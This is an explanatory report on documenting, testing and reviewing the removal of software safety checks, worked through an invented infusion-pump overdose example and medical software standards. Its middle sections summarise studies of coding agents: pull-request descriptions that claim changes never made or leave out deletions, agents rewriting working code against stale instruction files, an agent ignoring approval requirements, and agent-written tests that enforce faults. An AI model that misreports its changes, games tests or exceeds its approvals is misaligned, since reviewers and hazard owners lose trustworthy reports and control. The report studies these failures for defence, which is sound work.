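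In this case the engineers had decided not to write a check, so nobody deleted one. They had analysed every operation that could fail like this and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer within its maximum workload target of 80%, reasoning that each of the three was either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

The software came from Ariane 4, where this caused no trouble because the variable could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The function that failed did nothing useful on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the project had kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

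The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no reference in the source code to the justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. Several project partners had agreed to the decision, and the board praised the overall completeness of the programme's documents. But there were so many documents that the assumption behind the decision was, in the board's words, "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The board recommended giving justification documents the same attention as code and reviewing the substance of arguments.

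A comment at the unprotected conversion, such as "safe only at Ariane 4 velocities", might have prompted someone to compare the two rockets. But the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation system's requirements, so the comment might have changed nothing. A ground test with that trajectory would have exposed the fault even without a comment.

The Ariane case shows that the absence of a check should be recorded too. Once the pump developer deletes the ceiling, there is no line left to comment on, but the developer could still write "No rate limit here: relies on the input screen" in the description at the top of the function. Many code editors display that description to anyone who calls the function, so the developer of the import feature would have a good chance of seeing it.

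### Where developers leave their reasons

*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* measured how much of the rationale for code changes survives in ordinary projects. The researchers took 63 changes from five open-source Java projects and gathered 291 related bug reports, pull requests, code comments and commit messages (the short notes developers save with each change). Two people then marked every sentence that gave part of the rationale.

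They found the goal of the change for 61 of the 63, but the need for it for only 34. They found rejected alternatives for nine and constraints on the solution for none. The commit message explained the need in only ten of those 34 cases. In the other 24, the explanation was elsewhere, mostly in a bug report or pull request. Only three of the 68 sets of code comments contained any rationale.

In one example, a developer removed a networking feature from the OkHttp library with the commit message "Dropping ALPN support". The developer did this because the feature could crash programs on one version of Android, but that explanation was mainly in two bug reports. A developer who read only the commit message could easily think it was safe to put the feature back.

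These changes date from 2021 or earlier, so most of them probably involved no AI. The researchers also excluded large and mixed changes to make the reasons easier to attribute, and typical changes may be less well documented.

They built a tool, Argus, that uses a language model to find and summarise such sentences. It found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, though only about half of those it selected were relevant. It can't recover a need that nobody wrote down. Twelve Java programmers found the summaries useful for understanding unfamiliar changes, but the study didn't test whether they made better decisions.

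The common kinds of record preserve different things and reach different people:

| Record | What it can preserve | Who is likely to see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment beside the check | The hazard and the main assumption, in a line or two | Anyone who opens the file, including a coding agent | Disappears if someone regenerates the file |
| Commit message | The reason for one change | Someone who looks up the history of a line | Usually gives only the goal |
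| Bug report or pull request | The need, the incident behind it and rejected alternatives | Someone who follows a link or searches | The reason may be buried in a long discussion |
| Decision record | The full argument, its limits and who approved it | Someone who knows that it exists | Takes time to write and can go stale |
| Traceability link | Which hazard, requirement and test belong to the check | Safety engineers and auditors | Shows the connection without explaining the limit |
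| Saved prompts and agent logs | What the developer asked for and what the agent did | Usually nobody until something goes wrong | Long, and may contain no reason at all |

In 2011 Michael Nygard popularised a lightweight decision record, a short text file that software teams keep with the code. *One Size Fits All?* (2026) gives an example in his format, with headings for status, context, decision and consequences. An earlier template by Tyree and Akerman, described in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), also had a place for assumptions. The record for a safety check needs one too, because the rationale for a check usually fails when an assumption stops being true.

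*Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) calls the decision record the rarest of the standard files in research software projects and the most valuable for work with agents, because neither the code nor the tests show why someone chose a particular solution. But *Lore* (2026) argues that teams usually write these records for large choices, such as which database to use, and not for small ones, such as how one function handles errors. A pump's ceiling is one of these small choices. *Lore* proposes putting structured reasons in commit messages, which stay attached to the change. A commit message can still become misleading if its reason no longer applies to the current code.

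For a check that prevents serious harm, it seems best to use both a comment and a decision record. The comment catches the developer's attention, and the record contains the details that would clutter the code file.

### A decision record for the pump's ceiling

The comment could be two lines long:

```
# Overdose guard: an order may arrive in the wrong unit.
# Don't rely on the input screen. See decision 14.
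```

Decision 14, which is invented like the rest of the pump example, might read:

> Decision 14, dated 12 March 2026 and in force, is to refuse any infusion rate above 5 ml/h. If the pump runs too fast, the patient gets an overdose, and a dose labelled in milligrams instead of micrograms would be 1,000 times too large. The limit is 5 ml/h because the highest permitted dose is 100 micrograms an hour and the drug contains 20 micrograms per millilitre (100 ÷ 20 = 5). This assumes that the pump delivers only this drug, at this concentration, and that no patient needs more than 100 micrograms an hour. The check does not catch a wrong dose below the limit. For example, an order for 90 micrograms an hour instead of 10 runs at 4.5 ml/h and passes. Relying on the input screen instead was rejected because orders may one day come from somewhere else. A coding agent suggested the check, and Dana Whitlock,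 pump software engineer, confirmed the hazard and the calculation. Tomas Reyle, owner of the overdose hazard, approved the decision. The test is to send the function an order for 10 milligrams an hour and confirm that the motor does not start. The decision must be reopened if the drug, concentration, maximum dose, motor or source of orders changes. The check may be removed only if another safeguard between every source of orders and the motor enforces the same limit, someone has tested that safeguard, and the hazard owner approves the removal in writing.

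The record would have stopped the original deletion if the developer had read and followed it, because orders can reach the motor without going through the input screen. The assumptions also reveal a weakness in the check itself. If the hospital switched to a drug with 40 micrograms per millilitre, a rate of 5 millilitres an hour would still pass the check but would deliver 200 micrograms, twice the permitted dose.

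*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a standard for such records. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, know its limits, work it out again and challenge it. The record must also be true. Brandes points out that the usual decision record in software has no place for who had the authority to decide, what the decision doesn't cover or how to challenge it. The pump record includes the first two and names an owner who can hear a developer's objection.

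### Why a log of the AI's work is not a reason to keep its code

Suppose the team has saved the whole session in which the agent wrote the ceiling. In that session, a developer asked for a dose conversion "with sensible limits". The agent opened a settings file containing the number 100, added the check and ran the tests, which passed. The developer then accepted the change.

All of this could be accurate without showing that the pump needs the check. The log records how the line got into the program. A justification for keeping the line has to cover what could go wrong with the pump or for the patient without it, and whether anything else would prevent that. Brandes draws on a similar distinction in English law, between explaining how a public body reached a decision and giving reasons for it.

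The agent may also have written an explanation in the log, such as "adding a ceiling to prevent overdoses". As the evidence on faithfulness showed, this might not be why it added the line. Even if it was, the agent's intention wouldn't settle whether the ceiling should stay.

A log can still contain evidence of a hazard, such as a developer's request mentioning that nurses had twice confused milligrams and micrograms. Someone should copy that evidence into the comment or decision record. If the log contains no such evidence, the team still has to find out whether the hazard exists.

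The best time to record the reason for a check is before merging the change. Brandes argues that a record written later may be accurate, but readers can't tell it from a rationalisation. A team that has to reconstruct a reason months afterwards should label it as a reconstruction, so that nobody mistakes a guess for something the author knew.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

The description of a pull request is often the first explanation a reviewer reads, and agents now write many of these descriptions. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions with the code in 23,247 agent-written pull requests. They scored each description on three signals: whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its language fitted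 the type of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were badly inconsistent with the code.

The method missed 45% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, and about a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms, so the true share is uncertain. The rate varied from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The researchers classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common problem, found in 45.4%, was claiming a change the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, which is the more dangerous error when a check has been deleted. Among refactoring pull requests, 40.5% left out significant changes. The pump deletion would have been a refactoring change, and a description that mentioned only "simplified dose conversion" would have left out the removal of the check.

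Projects accepted only 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions badly mismatched their code, compared with 80.0% of the others. This difference is weak evidence that reviewers notice two deleted lines that the description omits. More than half of the mismatched pull requests came from Copilot, whose most common fault was claiming changes it had not made, and reviewers can easily reject a pull request that doesn't contain the promised work.

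Two other studies are more favourable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to the code than people's were (average scores of 0.94 and 0.93 on one measure). Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents did better than people on commit messages but slightly worse on summaries of whole pull requests. These scores measure general similarity, so "Simplified dose conversion" would probably score much the same whether or not the change removed the ceiling.

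This is another reason to base the flag for removed checks on the code and not on the description.

### Instructions that outlived their reasons

The closest test of whether written reasons affect deletion concerns instructions for coding agents, which many projects keep in a file such as CLAUDE.md. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects and found that the average file more than tripled in length over its life. Chakrabarti calls this "catastrophic remembering", meaning that people keep adding instructions but rarely dare to remove one.

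About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so when someone rewrote at least three-quarters of the file at once. Otherwise, the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. That is surprising if instructions become outdated with age, because people should then delete old ones more often. Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why the instructions are there. He expresses it as

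$$h(a) \approx \rho(a) \times s(a)$$

where *a* is the instruction's age, counted in saved changes to the file, and *h* is the chance that someone deletes it at that age. The chance that its reason is still recoverable is *ρ*, and *s* is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. When he fitted the model to the data, the chance of recovering a reason halved about every three changes. This fitted better than the rival explanations he tested, but the data can't show what the maintainers remembered.

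He then ran an experiment in which he controlled whether the reasons were kept. One AI model maintained a list of instructions that another used for writing tasks with hidden requirements, such as using a certain word exactly five times. The first model never saw the requirements, only incomplete feedback about failures. In one version, it could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that led to it, the suspected cause and what had happened since.

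After 51 rounds, the lists without comments were 211.3% longer than the reference list, while those with comments were 1.4% longer. Both met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, compared with 85.6% for the reference instructions, so in this test the comments kept the lists shorter but didn't make them work better.

A shorter, 15-round experiment showed that the content of the comments mattered. Maintainers that wrote comments but never read them lost about half of the benefit, and those that wrote a free-form account instead of structured comments lost almost all of it. Maintainers that received comments from unrelated tasks also kept their lists short, but the share of requirements those lists met was 5.1 percentage points lower. Irrelevant reasons seem to have led them to delete instructions they needed.

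This last result suggests that asking an AI tool to fill in missing reasons can be risky. If the tool writes "guards against an input the screen already blocks" beside the pump's ceiling, the next developer may delete the check more confidently than if there were no comment.

Reconstructed reasons are not always harmful, though. In a small test on instruction files from real projects, Chakrabarti had a model reconstruct comments from each project's history. An agent given these comments deleted 17.1% of a file's instructions, compared with 6.0% without them, and the remaining instructions worked better.

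In the experiment, when a maintainer deleted a useful instruction, a failure could appear in the next round and prompt it to restore the instruction. The pump, by contrast, gave no such warning before the overdose. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic removal.

### Which notes do agents follow?

A written reason is useful only while it is true. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested the effect of outdated instructions. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the working code used another, such as a different way of reporting messages. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each added a feature to every project, in 320 runs in total.

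The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code where code and documentation disagreed and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped. They think this happened because agents receive the instruction file as a command but the code only as information, so giving the code priority takes another command.

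That sentence would be risky for safety checks. Suppose the instruction file contains a rule that no pump function may exceed 5 millilitres an hour, but someone has already deleted the ceiling from the code. An agent told to follow the code would treat the unsafe version as correct. A team could add an exception requiring the agent to keep any safety limit that appears in either the code or the documentation, and to ask the limit's owner. Xu and Wu didn't test this exception.

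Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, approached the question from the other side, by giving agents a new instruction that conflicted with existing code. Their 5,625 trials covered choices that made no difference to whether the program worked, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. In one experiment all the existing code used one option and the researchers wanted the other:

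| Guidance given to the agent | Working code that used the wanted option |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule with priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

In four open-source projects, a written rule in the instruction file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120. The two studies seem to disagree about whether agents follow the code, but in both, agents usually followed a clear written instruction over the code.

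Zhu and colleagues also found that the agents copied patterns mainly from closely related files. The agents adopted an option in 96% of runs when three closely related files used it, but in only 4% when three similar files for another part of the program did. So even if functions elsewhere have a ceiling, a team can't assume that an agent will add one to a new pump function. The team should write the rule down and state that the rule takes priority.

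The tasks were mostly small, and the choices concerned conventions. An agent that reliably follows a convention, such as returning IDs as text, may be less reliable at following a safety rule that makes its task harder. Claude Code ignored two of four approval requirements in the earlier test, which is a reason not to rely on a written rule alone.

### The cost of keeping records

Teams can automatically check whether a record exists, but not whether it is true. Brandes made 164 altered copies of three invented decision records, each copy with one defect. A standard format check rejected every copy with a required field missing and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were empty. None of the checks in the paper would detect a false statement.

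People can also complete a form without giving a reason. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had published to explain why they restricted content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues changing the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

Records also go out of date. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed after they were first saved. Some of those files may still have been accurate, but another study found that in 23% of 356 public projects, the instruction files referred to code that no longer existed.

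Automatic records could reduce the work. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a system that records each assumption while an AI tool generates code, including routine ones that nobody would have time to document by hand. But somebody still has to find the few records that matter and confirm that they are right, so a team with thousands of records may be no better off than one with thousands of pages of agent logs.

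The records can also become larger than the code. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) describes an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein in which an agent rebuilt a deleted 239-line module three times from records of its purpose, decisions and tests. All three versions passed the 37 tests, but the records were 805 lines long. About 450 of those lines were test code, which the module might have needed anyway.

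It makes sense to write a full record only for checks that prevent serious harm, and to use a one-line comment or nothing for the rest. The main reason is the work of writing records and keeping them accurate. A lesser reason is that a small share of AI-written code is removed within days, which wastes any record of it. Pham and Ghaleb found that projects removed about 7% of the functions and classes that agents had added, typically after 3 days, compared with about 4% of human-written ones, typically after 34 days.

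### When does a record change a decision?

A record can change a decision only if the person or agent making the change sees it first. A comment beside the ceiling is enough for the developer tidying the pump function. The developer of the import feature may never open that function, so the warning has to be in its description or in the rules for connecting new sources of orders.

Regenerated code needs a different kind of record, because a comment disappears with the old file. Treude imagines an agent replacing a service and leaving out a safeguard that someone had added after an incident but never documented or tested. The rule behind the safeguard would have to be in the description the agent works from, preferably with a test.

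The content of a note about a check matters as much as its location. A note such as "Safety check, do not remove" may delay a deletion, but it gives the developer nothing to investigate. "Relies on 20 micrograms per millilitre" is more useful because it gives a developer who is changing the drug's concentration a reason to stop.

Agent logs, and approvals stored in a separate system, mostly help after something has gone wrong. If the pump gives an overdose, investigators can use them to find out who approved the deletion and what that person knew. The rules for regulated software often require traceability for similar reasons. But a signature can also put the blame on someone who had no realistic chance of preventing the error. Melo borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, where the nearest person takes the blame for a failure of the whole system.

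A team can make an audit record useful earlier by linking it to code review. When a diff deletes the pump's ceiling, the automatic flag could display decision 14 in the pull request and prompt the hazard owner to check whether the conditions for removing the ceiling have been met. The owner would then see the assumption about other sources of orders before approving the change.

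## Which removals can tests and tools catch before a person has to?

An automated test runs part of a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose the infusion pump's tests set doses of 5, 10 and 100 micrograms an hour and check that the motor runs at 0.25, 0.5 and 5 millilitres an hour. These tests pass both before and after the developer deletes the ceiling, because the ceiling affects only rates above 5 millilitres an hour and no test uses one.

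Real projects have similar gaps. Many functions reject bad input by raising an exception, which interrupts the program's normal work. According to *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026), half of the functions that raised exceptions during testing did so in at most 10% of their calls.

Coverage is the share of a program's lines that its tests run, and aviation software rules require stricter forms of it. High coverage can still leave behaviours untested. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) found untested behaviours, including exceptions and the handling of empty inputs, in all ten projects it examined, at rates of 6.6% to 29.3%, even though coverage was high.

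Deleting a safety check can raise test coverage. The pump function shown earlier has four lines, and the three tests run all of them except the refusal, so coverage is 75%. After the developer deletes the check, the tests run both remaining lines, and coverage rises to 100%.

### Deleting twelve checks on purpose

Mutation testing measures whether a program's tests would detect a fault. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small alteration, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, the mutant is "killed"; otherwise it "survives". For safety checks, the most useful alteration is deleting the check.

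Suppose the pump's software has 12 checks. The tool deletes the first, runs all the tests, puts the check back and moves on to the second. Nine deletions make a test fail and three don't, so the mutation score, the share of mutants killed, is 75%. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) says that researchers typically treat a score above 80% as good, though there is no accepted threshold. The list of the three deletions that no test caught matters more here than the score, because one of them may have removed the check that prevents an overdose.

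In this invented case, one surviving mutant involves a check that the drug's concentration is above zero. The same function already rejects zero a few lines earlier, and nothing changes the value in between. No input could make the two versions behave differently, so no test could kill this mutant, which researchers call equivalent. The check is redundant, and an engineer can delete it or keep it as a backup.

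The tests also miss the removal of a check that stops the pump from starting when its battery is below 10%, because they use a simulated battery that always reports a full charge. An engineer who knows what happens to a patient when a pump stops mid-infusion has to decide whether the check matters. If it does, someone should write a test for it.

The last deletion to survive the tests is the removal of the ceiling. If the tests send every order through the input screen, the ceiling looks redundant. A test that calls the function directly can order 10 milligrams, which makes the effect of the deletion obvious. Whether the tests catch this deletion therefore depends on where they enter the program, and someone has to decide whether the function must be safe whatever calls it.

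A mutant can also survive a test that sends a dangerous order if the test only checks that the program didn't crash. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) separates mutants that no test reaches, which need new tests, from mutants that tests reach but don't detect, which need stricter comparisons with the expected result.

Code that can be deleted without failing a test seems to be common. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which a median of 10.1% of the functions tried could be emptied without a test failing. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) examined a verification program he had written and found that 75 of its 112 refusal statements could each be deleted on its own with every test still passing.

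The team has to run mutation testing while the check still exists, ideally when someone adds it, because the tool can't try deleting a check that a developer has already removed.

### A test that names its hazard

A test for the ceiling could look like this:

```
def test_overdose_guard_wrong_unit():
    started = try_infusion(dose=10, unit="mg/h", concentration=20)
    assert not started, (
        "OVERDOSE HAZARD: an order in milligrams instead of "
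        "micrograms started the motor at 500 ml/h. "
        "The limit is 5 ml/h. See decision 14."
    )
```

Here `try_infusion` calls the pump function with a simulated motor and reports whether the motor started. If someone deletes the ceiling, the test fails and prints the message. If it printed only "expected False, got True", the developer might conclude that the test was out of date.

This test would still pass if someone raised the limit from 5 to 50, because the function would still refuse 500. A second test should therefore order 101 micrograms an hour, which is 5.05 millilitres. A third should confirm that 100 micrograms still runs, because a function that refused every order would pass the other two.

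Hazard tests also remain after some rewrites that delete comments. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the exception checks from 304 Java functions and asked models to restore them, using tests that expected the exceptions. Given only the function and those tests, GPT-5 Mini wrote code that passed the developers' tests in about 83% of single attempts. Extra information about the project raised this to 95%. But a model can pass without restoring the same check. Given only the 10-milligram test, it could set the pump's limit at 400 and pass.

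A developer or agent can delete the test along with the check, so changes to hazard tests should also need the hazard owner's approval.

### Contracts, static rules and proofs

An assertion is a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. A contract attaches such conditions to a function's inputs and results. The pump team could give the motor function a contract requiring a rate of 5 or less. If someone then deleted the ceiling from the conversion function, the contract would still prevent the motor from running too fast. But someone could delete the contract too. Many languages also let developers switch assertions off in the released version, so the team would have to confirm that they stay on.

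A static rule inspects code without running it. A simple rule lists every condition that a change deletes, including conditions deleted from files that remain, which the deletion warning in Wynter's experiment missed. A stricter rule might require every code path to the motor to include a comparison with `MAX_RATE`. Neither rule can show that 5 is the right limit or that a deletion is dangerous, just as AUMOVIO's tool couldn't determine whether a function's callers already guaranteed valid input.

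Formal proof covers far more than tests can. A tool tries to show mathematically that a stated property holds for every permitted input, for instance that no rate above 5 reaches the motor. If a developer removes the ceiling, the proof should fail. But if the engineers tell the tool to assume that no dose exceeds 100 micrograms, because the screen guarantees it, the proof succeeds without the ceiling and appears to justify the developer's mistake. Statements of required behaviour therefore need testing too, and *MutDafny* (2025) uses mutation to assess those written in Dafny, a language designed for proofs.

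The tools would respond differently to three changes to the pump:

| Tool | Ceiling deleted | Limit raised from 5 to 50 | Function regenerated without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that orders 10 milligrams | Fails | Passes | Fails, if it can still call the new function |
| Test that orders 101 micrograms | Fails | Fails | Fails, if it can still call the new function |
| Rule requiring a comparison with `MAX_RATE` | Warns | Doesn't warn | Warns |
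| Contract on the motor function, with its own limit of 5 | Refuses a dangerous order when one arrives | Same | Same, if the new code uses that motor function |
| Proof that no rate above 5 reaches the motor, for any dose | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Results from Google and Meta

During code review, Google shows developers surviving mutants, which are small deliberate changes to the code that the tests failed to catch. *Please fix this mutant* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,806 of them, half of which deleted code. Developers resolved 38% of the total, and 60% of those a reviewer had asked them to fix.

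The researchers also read 51 changes in which the author had resolved every mutant the reviewer asked about. In 46 of these, the author added or modified tests, sometimes after reorganising the code. Three led to a discussion, typically about whether the deleted code was redundant or needed more guards. The author then either explained the reason, which improved the documentation, or removed the redundant code. An unexplained check needs this kind of discussion, but it was rare even when a reviewer had asked about the mutants.

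*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a concern, such as a past privacy fault. A language model writes similar faults that the existing tests miss, then writes tests that catch them. In late 2024 the tool examined 10,795 classes, or units of code, and produced 571 tests. Keeping only tests that increased coverage would have discarded 277 of them. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. A pump maker could presumably start from overdoses instead, but the paper has no results for medical devices.

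The same tool uses a model to classify whether each mutant is equivalent to the original, a task similar to judging whether a check is redundant. When the model labelled a mutant equivalent, it was correct 79% of the time, or 95% with some simple preprocessing. If the 79% rate applied to deleted checks, about one in five of those labelled redundant would not be redundant.

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, look for removals more directly. Their system takes a risky proposed change and writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new, so each failure exposes a difference in behaviour. In September and October 2025 they asked 41 engineers whether such a difference was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. When the difference was intended, engineers needed only a few minutes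 to say so.

For the pump deletion, this system could detect that the old function rejected an order for 10 milligrams and the new one runs it. But the developer who tidied the code would probably say the change was intended, so the hazard owner should be asked instead.

### Why the agent should not write its own tests

An agent that deletes the ceiling can also write tests for the new code. One test might confirm that an order for 10 milligrams an hour runs the motor at 500 millilitres an hour. That test would pass until someone restored the ceiling, and its failure would then make the repair look like a mistake.

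Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests written by a language model enforce a fault, meaning they pass on the faulty code and fail on the correct code. They planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed in 145 past pull requests from three open-source projects. The model then wrote tests for the faulty code and revised them until they passed, without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.

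The faults were artificial, so these rates may not apply to everyday changes. But the imbalance makes sense, because the usual procedure keeps tests that pass and repairs or discards those that fail.

Agents' own tests are also weak where precautionary checks are likely to be. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that these tests caught 73.2% of mutants in code the task needed, but only 31.2% in code it didn't. The pump's ceiling could easily fall into the second group, since the dose conversion works without it.

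Using a different model to write the tests won't help much if it works from the same changed code. The expected result has to come from another source, such as decision 14, under which the motor must not start. A person, or an agent that hasn't seen the change, can write the test from that record. The agent making the change shouldn't have permission to edit the test.

### Tools that fail without warning

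*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a healthcare platform used for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. Coding agents wrote the platform, and other agents reviewed their work. The operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, tried each change in a private copy and approved it before release.

She could judge a page by using it, but she couldn't see whether a backup was usable, and the clearest failures were in hidden functions like this. Several backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running and nothing reported a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned results, so it would have shown 100% if two of 12 checks never ran and the other ten passed. In the most serious incident, a monitor classified long-running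 work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform.

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator said. She had failures recreated deliberately to check that the tests caught them. The pump team could likewise delete the ceiling in a copy of the code and check that the hazard test fails and the flag appears. It should repeat this regularly, because a working tool can later stop running. The study covers one platform, and the operator helped create the process she described, so it can't show that the process reduced faults.

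A test can also run properly and still cover too little. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave five coding systems sequences of three tasks from real Python projects. In one sequence, Claude Code, using a DeepSeek model, had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised, whereas the project's developer had defined two missing names once for the whole file. The agent's version passed the tests for that task and the next, but later project code relied on the missing names, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed.

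The whole file had to work with Python 3, but the early tests covered only part of it. Similarly, the tidied pump function was safe for its only current caller, and the existing tests checked for nothing more.

When they started from the developers' code, agents in the study completed 33.6% of later tasks with all earlier tests still passing, compared with 19.6% when they started from their own code. The gap disappeared when their own starting code passed every earlier test. Pan and colleagues therefore advise teams to rerun the tests from earlier tasks after every agent change. The agents in the study couldn't see those tests, so agents that can run them may do better.

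### What the hazard owner has to judge

Most human reviewers in the Braz experiment overlooked a missing range check, but a tool can find the change in behaviour from the pump deletion in minutes and attach decision 14. The hazard owner then has to decide whether an order for 10 milligrams an hour could ever reach the function and what it would do to a patient. The answers depend on the drug, the hospital and plans that may not be in any file.

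If the owner approves deleting the safety check, the hazard test will still fail. In the same pull request, someone has to either move the test to the safeguard that now enforces the limit or retire it and record why. Otherwise, an agent told to make the tests pass may delete the test without anyone having decided to retire it.

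## What do the rules for medical software require when a check is changed?

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed patients in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some and seriously injuring others (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

The Therac-20, an older model, contained the same software error that played a part in deaths in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner say that its hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that stop a machine from running in an unsafe state, reduced the consequences of the error. The Therac-25 lacked that independent protection and relied more on software. It did have an interlock system, but according to *Therac-25 software development and design*, the system was meant to cut the power when the hardware malfunctioned, and the computer monitored it. It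 therefore offered little protection against errors in the computer's own program.

The engineers who fitted the Therac-20's interlocks presumably wanted to prevent unsafe doses. Nobody seems to have realised that the interlocks were also hiding a software error, so the software looked more reliable than it was. Leveson and Turner warn that using a program heavily in one system doesn't make it safe in another. Someone who asked what the interlocks were for could have got a correct answer without learning about the error. Running the software away from patients with the interlocks disconnected might have exposed the error.

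The manufacturer also weakened a check that depended on the operator, when a later change let operators confirm treatment details by pressing the return key. Leveson and Turner say this made the machine easier to use at the expense of safety. They recommend recording the reasons for design decisions "so that decisions are not inadvertently undone in future modifications". They also caution against blaming the accidents on software errors alone. The full story may never be known, because there was no official investigation and, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, only partial information exists about how the company developed the software.

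Software checks probably matter more now than they did at the time of the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written about 30 years later, notes that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those backups.

### The dose ceiling as a risk control

Today's rules would require a manufacturer to do much more than approve a diff before deleting the infusion pump's dose ceiling. The main international standard for managing medical device risks is ISO 14971, current edition 2019. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. It calls a measure that reduces a risk a "risk control", and the manufacturer lists its risks and controls in a risk management file.

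A guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2009) sets out the steps for controlling risk in software. The manufacturer considers the options for controlling a risk, implements one or more of them and evaluates the risk that remains. It then looks for new risks that the controls create and confirms that the set of controls is complete.

Suppose the pump's file lists the ceiling as a control for overdoses. If a developer deletes the ceiling, the file is no longer accurate, and the manufacturer has to evaluate the remaining risk again. The developer would argue that the check can never fire, because the input screen already blocks high doses. That is a claim about probability, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains that traditional statistics can't give the probability of a software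 failure. If a manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. An overdose that could kill a patient is then a serious risk, however unlikely it seems.

### Analysing the change under IEC 62304

The standard for developing and maintaining medical software is IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2006), as currently amended by *Amendment 1* (2015). In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reported that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft of a second edition and was preparing another draft. The institute expects the second edition in 2029 at the earliest, if the final draft appears in 2028 as now planned.

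The standard divides software into three safety classes. Class A software can't injure anyone if it fails, class B software can cause non-serious injury, and class C software can cause serious injury or death. The manufacturer chooses a class by assuming that the software will fail and considering any protection outside it. The pump's software belongs in class C unless something else, such as a mechanical limit on the motor, would prevent a serious overdose.

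Clause 8.2, on change control, lets developers change controlled code only in response to an approved change request. If the request covered only the layout of the dose function, deleting the ceiling went beyond it. A coding agent's edit would also go beyond its request if it deleted a check while fixing something else. The person who approves the finished change still has to notice that it does more than the request allowed.

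The manufacturer must also analyse the risks of each software change (clause 7.4). It has to determine whether the change could introduce a new cause of harm and, for classes B and C, whether it could interfere with an existing risk control. Traceability records, which the manufacturer keeps for these two classes, help answer the second question. They link a hazardous situation to the software that could cause it, the control that prevents it and the test of that control. Before deciding whether to change the ceiling, an engineer who looks it up should therefore see that it is there to prevent an overdose.

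These duties cover much of the procedure described earlier for keeping the decision with a person. But the standard doesn't require an automatic flag on deleted conditions, so the manufacturer needs another way to link two deleted lines in a diff to an entry in the risk file.

### The US quality rule since February 2026

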